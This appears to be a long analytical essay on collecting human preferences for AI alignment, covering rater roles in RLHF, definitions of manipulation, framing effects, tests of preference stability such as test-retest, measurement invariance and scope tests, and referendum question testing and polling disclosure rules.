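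The size of a change in people's preferences cannot by itself show that something went wrong. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI system that interacts with people over time may shift their preferences. It measures the shift against a *baseline*, an estimate of how the preferences would have developed otherwise. Suppose 54% of a group want an assistant to share its political views when asked without preparation, compared with 50% of those who read a leaflet and 38% of those who discuss the issue with an AI model for an hour. The discussion lowered support by 16 points compared with no preparation, but by 12 compared with the leaflet, so a 15-point limit would forbid or permit it depending on the baseline. People may also change their minds a lot because they learned something important, so a limit of this kind works better as a signal to look more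 closely than as a test of manipulation.

The more serious difficulty is who provides the information. Citizens' assemblies bring together a cross-section of the public for weeks or months, and Revel and Pénigaud note that sponsors and organisers choose the experts, priorities and pace. The assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the issues they were given. Members also form bonds, which may lead them to consider the common good or simply to conform. The result suggests what the rest of the public might think if they had taken part, so it would be wrong to report it as what the public thinks now.

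Revel and Pénigaud propose "AI Reflectors" to reduce the organisers' role. A language model would ask people open questions in private, offer them facts, objections and other people's experiences, and then summarise where the group agrees and disagrees. Their comparison of methods lists framing as "heavy" in ordinary polls and "none" in AI Reflectors. The "none" rating is hard to accept, because the model would choose which objection to raise and when. They themselves warn of coercion, false information and people deferring to the model. They also cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI model lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Such persuasion is welcome when the belief is false, but it could decide the result when the question is whether assistants should share political views.

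For these reasons, Revel and Pénigaud want such summaries to serve as "compasses" that help a society think, not as binding decisions. People cannot check how a model weighed their words the way voters can see that an election counts them equally, and nobody can hold the model responsible. This matters especially for AI developers, because if a company trains an assistant directly on such a summary, the summary binds the assistant's users in practice, even if the organisers called it advice.

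### The rater's job

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the right standard depends on the raters' role, whereas the three views above assume that one standard fits everyone who answers. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, give *evidence* about a fact or about what a community believes, or have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public. The table shows how the appropriate question and the meaning of disagreement change with the role.

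| Rater's job | Coyne's example of a question | If raters disagree with the designers | If raters disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | The designers may overrule them | Treat it as noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | The designers should take it into account | Some of them are probably mistaken |
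| Give evidence about community standards | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | The designers should take it into account | Record the split, which is the finding |
| Exercise authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | The raters' decision should stand | Settle it by a fair rule |

The same act can therefore be proper in one project and improper in another. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to "our preferences". They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Both practices are appropriate when the raters' job is to apply the researchers' judgement to more cases. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless"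 for themselves and did not filter raters by agreement. Coyne notes that they also discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which made the ratings weaker as independent evidence.

Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Coyne would have such a group decide politically controversial questions, for example whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks a decision to refuse needs democratic input. By the same reasoning, the public should decide whether an assistant may share its political views.

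Few existing projects meet that standard. OpenAI's 2025 study did not, because the company kept the final decision, though it said so openly. Coyne warns that less open developers might practice "responsibility laundering", advertising their raters as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control of the result, so that responsibility for harm appears to pass to the raters.

According to Coyne, *Collective Constitutional AI* is probably a mixture of authority and evidence. But Anthropic's researchers wrote the first statements, limited the length of the public's constitution to match the company's own, and reworded the results for training. Those choices extend the developer's judgement, and Coyne regards authority and extension as flatly inconsistent. The exercise still has some value, but calling the result "the public's constitution" overstates the public's role in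 it.

One objection is that the developer assigns the raters' jobs, so a company that does not want to be bound could treat a political question as a matter of style, where Coyne thinks a designer's own taste is enough. Coyne's criteria for choosing a job can also conflict, because keeping responsibility with the company favours raters who extend its judgement, while democratic legitimacy favours raters with authority. Once a developer has declared what the raters are for, we can say which kinds of influence are compatible with that, but whether it chose the right job is a separate political argument.

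### Proposed marks of manipulation

Philosophers have considered whether all manipulation is intentional. If it is, a question-setter who slants a question by accident has not manipulated anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires only wanting someone to do a certain thing and being reckless about how one gets them to do it. Software makes the issue harder because an algorithm can try many versions of a screen and keep whichever produces the most clicks, without anyone intending the resulting method. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* therefore focuses on influence that is not accidental, whether or not anybody intended it.

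Concealment is another proposed mark of manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Question order, which people seldom notice, fits this definition. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that concealment is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. In one of his examples, a father manipulates his daughter without hiding anything. He repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a nurse assisting at an operation may influence a patient without the patient noticing, but this is not manipulation.

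A third idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this excludes nearly every survey effect, because people still think about a slanted question when they answer it. A looser reading would include graphic warnings about smoking, which work through emotion but do not seem obviously manipulative. Klenk proposes instead that manipulators do not care whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. He first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he says the first word wrongly suggested someone lazy, when a manipulator may plan with great care.

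This version suits surveys well. A question-setter might try a hundred wordings and publish the one that gets the most support. They would be choosing it without considering whether it helps people understand the issue, so it would be clear only by luck.

The last mark of manipulation is that the influence serves the influencer or harms the target. Self-interest is a good reason to look closely, but it cannot define manipulation, because people also manipulate others to help them. Someone might trick a friend into staying away from an abusive partner, and many people would still think an honest approach would have been better.

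Some philosophers doubt that any single definition of manipulation will work. Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful in practice to identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether that feature is objectionable.

### Harm without manipulation

A biased question can do serious harm even when nobody has manipulated anyone. A question-setter might copy "forbid" from an old questionnaire without thinking of "allow", with no intent to sway the answers, nothing to hide and nothing to gain. A developer who follows the result will still train the model on a majority that depended on one verb, and the innocence of the mistake doesn't help the people affected. Whether the question-setter manipulated anyone depends on their conduct, not on the harm, which comes from the recorded answers and how people use them.

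Now suppose a colleague mentions the other wording, and the question-setter, who likes the result, does not bother to check it. This would probably count as manipulation under Baron's account, because the question-setter wants a certain result and is reckless about the means. It would not count under an account that requires a plan to mislead. "Negligence" may be the clearer word, since it describes the failure without implying such a plan.

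Manipulation can also do no harm, as when someone writes a slanted question but nobody's answer changes. Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues would call this only attempted manipulation, because they reserve the term "manipulation" for influence that succeeds. The slanted question would still be a reason to distrust that person's next survey.

### Five cases

The table applies the four marks to five ways of influencing a result.

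| Case | Intended to change answers? | Hidden from participants? | Gives participants reasons? | Possible benefit to the question-setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training raters to follow a preference model | Yes | Not the rule, but perhaps its purpose | It teaches a rule | Data that suit the algorithm |
| Two-sided briefing, vetted by both sides | Yes, by informing people | No | Yes | Small, if others control the content |
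| One-sided preamble | Usually | Not the text, but perhaps what it omits | For one side only | A larger majority |
| Seed statements written by the developer | It shapes what people propose | Perhaps who wrote them | It gives examples | Rules close to its own |
| Reporting cut-off chosen after seeing the data | No | Yes | No | A preferred headline |

Teaching hired raters the standard they are paid to apply is not manipulation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with worked examples and practice, an open and ordinary way to train someone. The same training would be improper for a panel chosen to represent the public, because it would replace the judgement the developer claims to be collecting. Publishing the trained raters' choices simply as "human preferences" would also be misleading, even if no rater objected to the training.

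The two-sided briefing is the easiest to defend because it is open and works by giving reasons. But it would bias a poll of current opinion, since people who have read it no longer represent a public that has not. It may also leave out other positions. For example, a briefing that contrasts "assistants should share political views" with "assistants should stay silent" omits an assistant that gives its view only when asked, and even the most careful vetting by both camps might not reveal the omission.

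A one-sided preamble looks worse, but whether it is manipulative depends partly on what readers are told about it. Suppose a survey begins with a warning, which may be true, that assistants could sway elections, and support for letting them share their views falls from 54% to 42%. Ipsos, in its questions on national service, and Persuasion UK, in its arguments against rejoining the European Union, both used slanted material on purpose and told readers so. A campaign that used the same material and published only the final percentage would be manipulating its readers, even though participants had answered sincerely.

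The seed statements in Anthropic's public constitution exercise are a mixed case. The researchers had a good reason to provide examples, and they published the list. Nothing in their account suggests that they wanted particular rules to win. But describing the first statements as coming from "people like you" concealed who had written them, and some participants might have voted differently if they had known. This looks like too little care about authorship, which matters more than usual when the writers work for the company the rules are meant to govern.

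If a developer chose seeds in order to win, that would resemble what the political scientist William Riker called "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include gerrymandering and amendments designed to sink a bill. The manipulator arranges the situation so that people's sincere choices produce the desired result, without changing their beliefs.

An analyst can mislead readers without influencing any answers by choosing a cut-off after seeing the data. In the invented ratings of worry about AI, a stricter cut-off moved AI escaping human control ahead of job loss. Someone who looks at both results and publishes only the more convenient one misleads readers, so a definition of manipulation has to cover more than tricks played on respondents. An analyst may also find a good reason for a different cut-off only after seeing the answers, and can legitimately use it by reporting both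 results along with the reason. Fixing the cut-off in advance doesn't make it honest if the analyst chose it because a pilot had shown which fear it would put first.

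## Which tests can tell a stable preference from an effect of the question?

Even a well-meaning question writer cannot tell from one set of answers how many people had a view before they read the question. That requires collecting more answers under different conditions. Researchers can change the question's presentation and check that people's answers stay the same, or change its substance and check that the answers change too.

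### Choices that hold in every frame

Economists face this problem when they try to infer what is good for people from what they choose. *(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) describes a choice by its set of options, *A*, and its frame, *f*, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. If a person picks x over y in every frame, x ranks above y for that person. If the choice depends on the frame, neither ranks above the other.

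Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count x as better than y only if a person never chooses y when both are available, however the choice is framed and whatever other options are offered. To apply this test, a developer could show a rater responses A and B in both orders, under several instructions, and with and without a third response. A rater who never picks B when A is available prefers A. If the rater picks each of them at least once, the pair stays unranked.

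If someone chose an option in an accepted frame, the relation never ranks it below another option on the same list. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that the rankings cannot run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, as long as the analyst knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options.

Deciding what counts as a frame can be hard. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time when the person chooses belongs to the act of choosing, so it can be a frame. By this test, "lists its sources" describes a response, but "appeared on the left" does not. Asking raters which response would be better for a divided country is less clear, because it may call for a different judgement.

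The method can also fail to detect a clear preference. In an example from Salant and Rubinstein, a person gives each option a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that option, and chooses the highest product. If x has a weight of 3 and y a weight of 1, the person picks x when each has one advertisement, but picks y when y has four and x has one. Enough advertising can make any option win, so the method ranks no option above another, even though the person gives x three times the weight of y.

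Adding a frame to the test can remove rankings but not create them, so whoever selects the frames influences which preferences the test finds. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if evidence shows that the person misperceived the options, for example because they had to read the information in a dark room. A quiz showing that raters had misread a double negative would be similar evidence. Bernheim and Rangel also see problems with following whatever a person chooses in most frames, partly because an analyst can invent any number of variants of a frame.

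In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2017) tested whether such a cautious relation can still narrow down which options people prefer. They applied it to 102 students' choices between payment plans and to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 people living alone, and analysed only the people whose choices contradicted each other. The menus of payment plans held about 2.5 options on average, and the relation narrowed them to 1.3. So people who sometimes contradict themselves can still have mostly clear preferences, at least about money and food. The study did not test changes in wording, though, and views on how an assistant should handle politics may be much less settled.

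### When each person answers only once

Most surveys show each person one wording, so nobody can see who would have answered differently under another. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what a split-ballot experiment can still establish. Their main result rests on four assumptions:

- The wording does not change which option people actually prefer.
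- Who gets which wording is unrelated to how they would answer, as when chance decides.
- People who would give the same answer under both wordings prefer what they choose.
- Nobody moves against the frame, by supporting a proposal under the unfavourable wording and opposing it under the favourable one.

Suppose 62% of people support a rule for AI assistants under a favourable wording and 44% support it under an unfavourable one. Anyone who supports the rule under the unfavourable wording would also support it under the favourable one, so 44% are consistent supporters. Likewise, the 38% who oppose it under the favourable wording are consistent opponents. The answers of the remaining 18% depend on the wording.

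| Group | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent supporters | Support | Support | 44% |
| Consistent opponents | Oppose | Oppose | 38% |
| Moved by the wording | Support | Oppose | 18% |

Together, 82% of people are consistent. Their support is:

44 / (44 + 38) = 53.7%

With 1,000 people per wording, chance typically moves this figure by about 1.3 points. The experiment cannot determine what the other 18% prefer. Support in the whole population is 62% if all of them want the rule and 44% if none do. The rule has a majority only if more than a third of them want it, and a larger sample would not show whether they do. The earlier example of "forbid" and "allow" has the same problem: 42 people would let the assistant speak under either verb and 46 would stop it under either, so true support could be anywhere from 42% to 54%.

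Even these bounds assume that nobody moves against the frame. Some people might, for instance because a slanted question annoys them. If there were no limit on how many people did, the 62% and 44% would be compatible with true support anywhere from 6% to 100%.

A stronger assumption can settle whether a majority supports the rule. If people whose answers change with the wording are at least as favourable to the rule as everyone else, support is at least 53.7%. If they are less favourable, support could be anywhere from 44% to 53.7%, so there may or may not be a majority.

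Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people whom the wording moves with consistent people who are like them in other ways. In a hypothetical example, half the population uses AI often, and the wording raises their support only from 60% to 70%. The other half rarely uses AI, and the wording raises their support from 28% to 54%. The overall figures are still 44% and 62%. Among consistent people, 66.7% of frequent users and 37.8% of rare users want the rule. If the people whom the wording moves resemble the consistent people in their own half, overall support is the average of these two figures, 52.3%. But this estimate would be wrong if, for example, trusting people in both halves were easier to sway and more likely to want the rule.

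An experiment can also change how easily people are swayed. Suppose the original participants had ten seconds to answer, and a second random group has no time limit. In the second group, support is 58% under the favourable wording and 48% under the unfavourable one. Consistent supporters make up 48% of this group, compared with 44% of the original one, and consistent opponents make up 42%, compared with 38%. The people who became consistent because of the extra time therefore split evenly. If the remaining 10% would also split evenly, total support is 53%. This estimate assumes that extra time doesn't change what people want. Anyone who thinks people form preferences while answering will doubt that assumption.

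Goldin and Reck applied their method to a US company that changed its pension plan in 1998. When employees had to opt in, 49.1% joined, and when they had to opt out, 85.9% did. So 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of these preferred to join. Matching employees by pay, age, sex and race gave an estimate of 75.0% for the whole workforce. A model in which people override the default only when enough is at stake for them gave 69.2%. The estimates differ by several points, but in all of them most employees wanted to join, and the company may not need a more precise figure.

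Some people think that anyone whose answer depends on the frame has no preference worth counting. On that view, 53.7% is the final answer in the first example. Goldin and Reck point out that excluding these people can change the result of a referendum that requires more than a simple majority. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds, and support is 80% under one wording and 50% under another. If half the voters see each wording, 65% vote for it and it fails. If only consistent voters count, 71.4% support it and it passes. But that would ignore 30% of the electorate, who may care a great deal about the outcome.

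### Asking the same person again

*Test-retest* checks ask people the same question twice. The delay should be long enough that they don't repeat their first answer from memory, but short enough that they are unlikely to have changed their minds.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They were more consistent where they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than where they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

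With so few people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so someone answering at random would have matched their first choice perhaps 40% of the time, compared with the 68.0% observed. But participants were judging responses to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs of responses that differed substantially. Raters judging responses to a stranger's question may well be less stable.

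Some judgements are more consistent when repeated. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the other scores all changed by one point. Perhaps people find it easier to judge whether two texts are alike than to say which they prefer.

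The scale also affects how stable answers appear. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), workers rated how positive or negative 180 words and phrases were on a nine-point scale, then rated them again. They gave a different rating 37% of the time, but the average change was only 1.27 points. These workers would look much less reliable if a check required identical ratings than if it required only that a word stayed positive.

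Researchers sometimes measure a different kind of reliability by splitting the data at random and comparing the halves. *LLMAdBench* (2026) did this for people's preferences about advertisements in AI responses. Reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they did not, where 1 would be perfect. The overall ranking would therefore probably be similar with another sample. But this test can't detect a slanted question, because both halves answered the same question and would still agree closely. It also can't show whether any individual would give the same answer twice.

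*Transitivity* checks need no delay. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this as an alternative to test-retest, though it presents only the theory. A single set of three responses is a weak check, since a rater choosing at random would pass 75% of the time. If the rater compares all ten pairs of five responses, random choices would pass only about 12% of the time. A rater who always prefers the longer response would pass every time, whatever the developer asked.

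### Whether "helpful" means the same to everyone

That rater and people who consistently read "helpful" in different ways both show why repetition isn't enough. *Measurement invariance* tests check for such differences between groups, but they need several questions about the same construct.

Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, set out the standard model. A person's score on one question is:

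score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The *loading* is how much the score rises when the person's view of the construct rises by one unit. The *intercept* is the score when that view is at zero. Suppose three groups rate how helpful responses are, and the developer wants to measure how useful the information is. Suppose also that everyone values the usefulness of the information at 4 in one response and 6 in another.

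| Group | Intercept | Loading | Score for the response valued at 4 | Score for the response valued at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

Groups A and B have the same loading, so a two-point difference in usefulness changes both groups' scores by the same amount, but B scores everything one point lower. If group A rates one response and group B rates an equally useful one, A's response gets the higher score. Group C has a lower loading, perhaps because half of its score depends on politeness, which is the same for both responses.

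A lower loading in one group can decide a close result. Suppose group A values response X at 6 and Y at 4, while group C, which is equally large, values X at 4 and Y at 6. Opinion is evenly balanced, but if group C's lower loading leads its members to score Y at 5 instead of 6, X averages 5 and Y averages 4.5. Group C's preference then counts half as much as group A's because of how its members read one word.

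Researchers test for these problems in order, checking first that the same questions measure the construct in every group (*configural* invariance), then that the loadings are equal (*metric*), and then that the intercepts are equal too (*scalar*). Only scalar invariance justifies comparing averages. Under a common rule for large samples, researchers reject a level if a standard index of model fit falls by more than 0.01 and a second index also worsens.

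Few datasets pass such tests completely. Zercher and colleagues examined three questions about equality, understanding other people and caring for nature, which 173,071 people in 15 European countries had answered between 2002 and 2012. They treated each country in each survey round as one group, which gave 90 groups. The exact test justified comparing the averages of 37 groups, and a newer test that tolerates small differences justified comparing 73. Simulations suggest that small differences do little harm, but the analyst chooses how large a difference to tolerate.

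*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* found the same difficulty with questions about AI when it compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. All its scales passed the metric test but failed the scalar one. Researchers could therefore compare how AI use relates to critical thinking in the two groups, but should be careful about saying which group scores higher. The international studies by OpenAI and Anthropic, which together covered dozens of countries, would need similar checks before anyone ranked countries by their average answers.

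*Differential item functioning* analysis tests one question at a time. A developer that asks raters how "helpful" each response was could also ask whether it was accurate, complete and easy to act on. Analysts would then match raters from different groups who gave the same answers to those three questions, and compare their "helpful" scores. A remaining gap suggests that the two groups use the word differently. But if one group marks everything one point lower, matching will pair its members with people in the other group who thought less of the response, and the analysis will miss the difference. It also cannot detect a misreading that all groups share.

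### Reference points and interviews

*Anchoring vignettes* can show that one group rates more harshly than another. Everyone rates the same few described cases on the scale used for the real question, and the researcher interprets each person's answer relative to those ratings. Gary King and colleagues made the method well known in 2004 with a survey about political influence. People in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each person had rated the same fictional citizens.

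For AI ratings, three standard responses could show how each rater uses the scale. Suppose one rater scores a weak, a middling and a strong response at 2, 4 and 6, while another scores them at 4, 6 and 7. If both give a new response 5, the first rater places it between middling and strong, and the second places it between weak and middling. The method works only if raters understand the standard responses in the same way and judge them as they judge everything else. If they disagree about which standard response is the strong one, their scores can't be compared this way.

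An easier substitute is to measure each rater's scores against their own average. *ELQA* (2022) did this for answers to questions about English, because some raters score more generously than others even when they rank the answers the same way. It converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's mean. This works if all raters see a similar mix of answers. A rater who happens to get mostly bad answers will look harsh, and the correction will raise their scores without justification. It also erases a rater's sincere belief that nearly all the answers are bad.

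*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) instead used raters' written reasons to turn their choice between four categories into a score from 0 to 100. Two raters who had picked the same category for different reasons could then get different scores. This recovers detail that the categories hide, but only if the explanations are accurate. They may not be, since people in Wu's experiment fluently justified choices they had not made.

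Researchers use *cognitive interviews* to examine how people reach an answer. An interviewer asks a participant to think aloud while answering, or to rephrase the question, and follows up on particular terms. If the question is whether assistants should give their own political views, the interviewer might ask what situation the participant had in mind. One person may have pictured a user asking for the assistant's opinion, while another pictured the assistant volunteering it.

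Ghafouri and colleagues list interviews among the ways to find raters who interpret a criterion differently. A dozen interviews are often enough to expose a serious misunderstanding, but they can't show how common it is. The interviewer's questions may also prompt participants to consider distinctions they would otherwise have ignored.

### Changing the substance

In a *scope test*, unlike a framing experiment, the question-setter changes something that ought to matter and checks that the answers change too. Scope tests became standard in environmental economics after 1993, when a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government not to rely on surveys whose answers barely changed with the amount of damage. The survey on migrating birds described earlier is the classic example of a survey that fails this test.

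A survey about AI could ask separate groups whether they would support a safety check that delayed a new model by one month or by two years. Support should be lower for the two-year delay if people see delay as a drawback, but it could be higher if they want AI development to slow down, as many Americans do. Whoever writes the question has to decide beforehand which direction counts as a pass, perhaps after asking participants whether they would welcome a delay. In a rating task, one version of a response could contain a single wrong date and another five. Raters who are judging accuracy should give the second a lower score.

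Giving the versions to different people is a stricter test, because someone who sees both may mark one lower when the comparison makes the expected answer obvious. It is also useful to include a check in which nothing differs. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* sometimes saw two identical responses, and gave them the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements.

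Passing a scope test shows that answers change with the quantity at stake, but not that they change by the right amount. With a large enough sample, the difference between $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 would be statistically significant. Failing the test doesn't always mean that the answers reflect no real preference. People who believe that an assistant must never deceive its users may judge a small lie as harshly as a large one.

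### Stable and wrong, or unstable and sincere

The main objection to these tests is that people can answer consistently while misunderstanding what the question is meant to measure, or inconsistently because they are sincerely torn. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the first problem, since their method treats a bias that affects people under both wordings as a preference. The table shows how four invented raters would probably respond to the tests.

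| Rater | Same question later | Reworded question | More useful information added | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything 10 | Same score | Same score | Same score | Gives no reasons specific to the response |
| Clicks at random | Score changes | Score changes | No pattern | Gives no reasons specific to the response |
| Reads "helpful" as "polite" | Same score | Same score, if the word stays | Same score | Talks about tone |
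| Is torn between frankness and neutrality | Score changes | Score changes | Score tends to rise | Gives reasons on both sides |

A developer who only repeats questions would keep the first and third raters and discard the fourth, who has thought hardest about the issue. The scope test and the interview can distinguish this rater, who is torn, from one who answers at random.

Repeating a comparison does little to show whether people who change their answers have a mild preference or none. Suppose people choose the same response twice in 68% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. Everyone might have a mild preference worth recording and pick their preferred response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or 36% of people might never change their answer while the other 64% have no preference and choose at random, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. If the developer asks a third time, both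 explanations predict that 52% of people will give the same answer all three times. With a fourth round, the predictions differ only slightly, at 41% and 44%.

Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to train a model on a mild preference, such as when a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts. But a developer can only tell such a preference from an answer that merely follows the wording or order by deliberately varying both and recording which version each person saw.

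Removing unstable answers can therefore change whose views count. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on pairs where people had called one response much better, because people had repeated slight preferences less reliably. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can predict clear preferences, but in a collective decision it would exclude people with moderate views. The earlier analysis of harm ratings found that removing inconsistent raters produced a stricter standard.

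### What a minimal programme would cost

Ghafouri and colleagues call the smallest useful investment in such tests an open question, but it can be roughly estimated. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes. Suppose a project pays 1,000 raters at that rate to make 20 comparisons each in half an hour. They would work 500 hours in total and earn $7,000. The table gives invented but realistic sizes for four tests.

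| Test | Extra hours for participants | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| Give two wordings to random halves of the raters | 0 | $0 |
| Ask 200 raters to return for 10 repeats each, half of them reworded | 50 | $700 |
| Add two scope items per rater | 50 | $700 |
| Hold 15 one-hour cognitive interviews before the study | 15 | $210 |

This adds $1,610, or 23%, to the total paid to raters. That figure excludes recruitment fees and the researchers' time, and the interviews alone could take one person a week or two to run and analyse. With 1,000 ordinary repeats and 1,000 reworded ones, the project could detect that rewording changes answers more often than time alone does if the two rates differ by more than about five percentage points. The difference would have to be somewhat larger if a few raters account for most of the changes.

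The tests can stay the same size as the project grows, because their precision depends on the number of people tested rather than the total number of ratings. If the project collected ten times as many comparisons, the same tests would add about 2%. Comparing countries or language groups requires more testing. Three standard responses for each of the original 1,000 raters would take another 75 hours and cost $1,050, and invariance tests would require extra questions about each construct and a few hundred people in every group.

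## Which rules and procedures keep the question-setter in check?

Testing a question costs little, but a question-setter who dislikes the test results can choose not to report them. Most safeguards against this either let someone else examine the question before people answer it or create a record that outsiders can examine afterwards.

### An official tester

In the United Kingdom, the independent Electoral Commission tests proposed referendum questions. Section 104 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires it to publish any views it has on whether a question is intelligible. Under the Commission's guidelines, the question should also be neutral. Parliament receives this advice while it can still change the wording, but doesn't have to follow it.

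For the 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Commission had Ipsos test it in late 2012, through interviews with 203 people and ten focus groups with 62 people in total. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports that participants understood the question and could give the answer they intended, but both supporters and opponents of independence felt that "Do you agree" leaned towards yes, though they expected it to sway only the very undecided. The Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish Government promptly accepted.

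Polls suggest that this edit made a small difference at most. In January 2012 Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer, tested three wordings on 3,090 Scots, split into separate groups of about 1,030. PR Newswire's *Ashcroft Poll Reveals Bias in SNP'S Referendum Question* (2012) reports that 41% supported independence when asked "Do you agree", 39% when asked "Do you agree or disagree", and 33% when asked to choose between becoming independent and remaining part of the United Kingdom. Chance could easily explain the two-point gap but not the eight-point one.

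That poll did not include the wording the Commission later chose, but Ford, Johns and Garry tested it in 2021, when they randomly assigned 2,837 Scots to one of three questions. Support was highest with "Do you agree", at just over half, and lowest with a choice between remaining in the United Kingdom and leaving it. The Commission's wording came in between, and only the gap between the highest and lowest was large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. So replacing yes and no with two named options probably matters more than removing "Do you agree".

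The Commission recommended that replacement for the referendum on European Union membership. In 2015 the government proposed to ask "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The research agency GfK tested this question in five focus groups, 24 long interviews and 65 short ones. The Electoral Commission (2015) reported that people understood it, but some thought it biased because it mentioned only remaining and made "yes" the answer for that side. The Commission did not consider the wording significantly leading, but still recommended a change, partly because Leave campaigners might not accept a vote to remain as legitimate. The new question added "or leave the European Union", and voters chose between the two named options.

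The Commission had itself suggested the rejected wording in 2013, in its advice on an earlier bill. It also proposed the remain-or-leave version then, but had not fully tested it. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013) records that the Commission had not heard campaigners' views on that version either. By 2015 it had fully tested the version and heard those views.

Three pollsters also compared wordings that year by putting each version to a random half of their sample. Number Cruncher's *UK EU referendum* reports two of these comparisons, and YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) reports the third. The table gives the percentage-point lead for staying in the EU.

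| Pollster | Lead when "yes" meant staying in | Alternative version | Lead in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 18 | Two named options | 10 |
| ComRes | 27 | Two named options | 18 |
| YouGov | 7 | "Yes" meant leaving | 8 |

The YouGov result counts against both reasons people gave for calling the question biased. The alternative wording it tested mentioned only leaving and made it the "yes" answer, yet the lead for staying in did not fall. The other two results suggest that naming both options helped the Leave side. They agree closely, but neither is convincing by itself. If ICM and ComRes had about 500 people in each half, chance alone would typically move the gap between the two leads by about six points. Leave won in 2016 by about four points, so an effect of eight or nine points would have been enough to decide the referendum if it survived months of campaigning, which means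 that even a tester with no stake in the outcome can change it.

In *How much does the referendum question matter?*, Lorraine Murray of Ipsos accepts that such tests can establish only whether people perceive a question as neutral, because nobody knows the "true" result. She argues that a test can still stop arguments about the wording from distracting people from the issue or undermining their faith in the outcome. McEwen notes in *A Question of Fairness?* that both campaigns accepted the new Scottish question, so the test there succeeded by that standard. McEwen adds that no wording could have told voters what independence would involve.

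Political groups can also organise complaints that a question is biased. In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, Renwick and Hazell note that many public submissions on the EU referendum question echoed the one from UKIP, which wanted to leave, while Labour sent no official submission. The Commission acknowledged that such responses might not represent the public. Renwick and Hazell suggest that when only one side makes its case, the Commission could consult experts on campaigning or marketing. They also suspected that "Leave" would make a better slogan than "Remain", an effect that interviews about the ballot paper would be unlikely to reveal.

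### What a pollster has to publish

Opinion polls rarely go through an independent test, so the polling profession relies on disclosure. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires members who release results to name the sponsor and give the exact wording, the answer options, the instructions, and any earlier material that might reasonably have influenced the answers. A pollster who reported 45% support for national service would therefore also have to show the earlier questions about teenage crime.

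AAPOR members must explain how they weighted the data and whose answers they excluded. Within 30 days of a request, they must also describe how they trained and supervised interviewers and coders. AAPOR also expects them to share anonymised data, though they may hold it back for up to a year.

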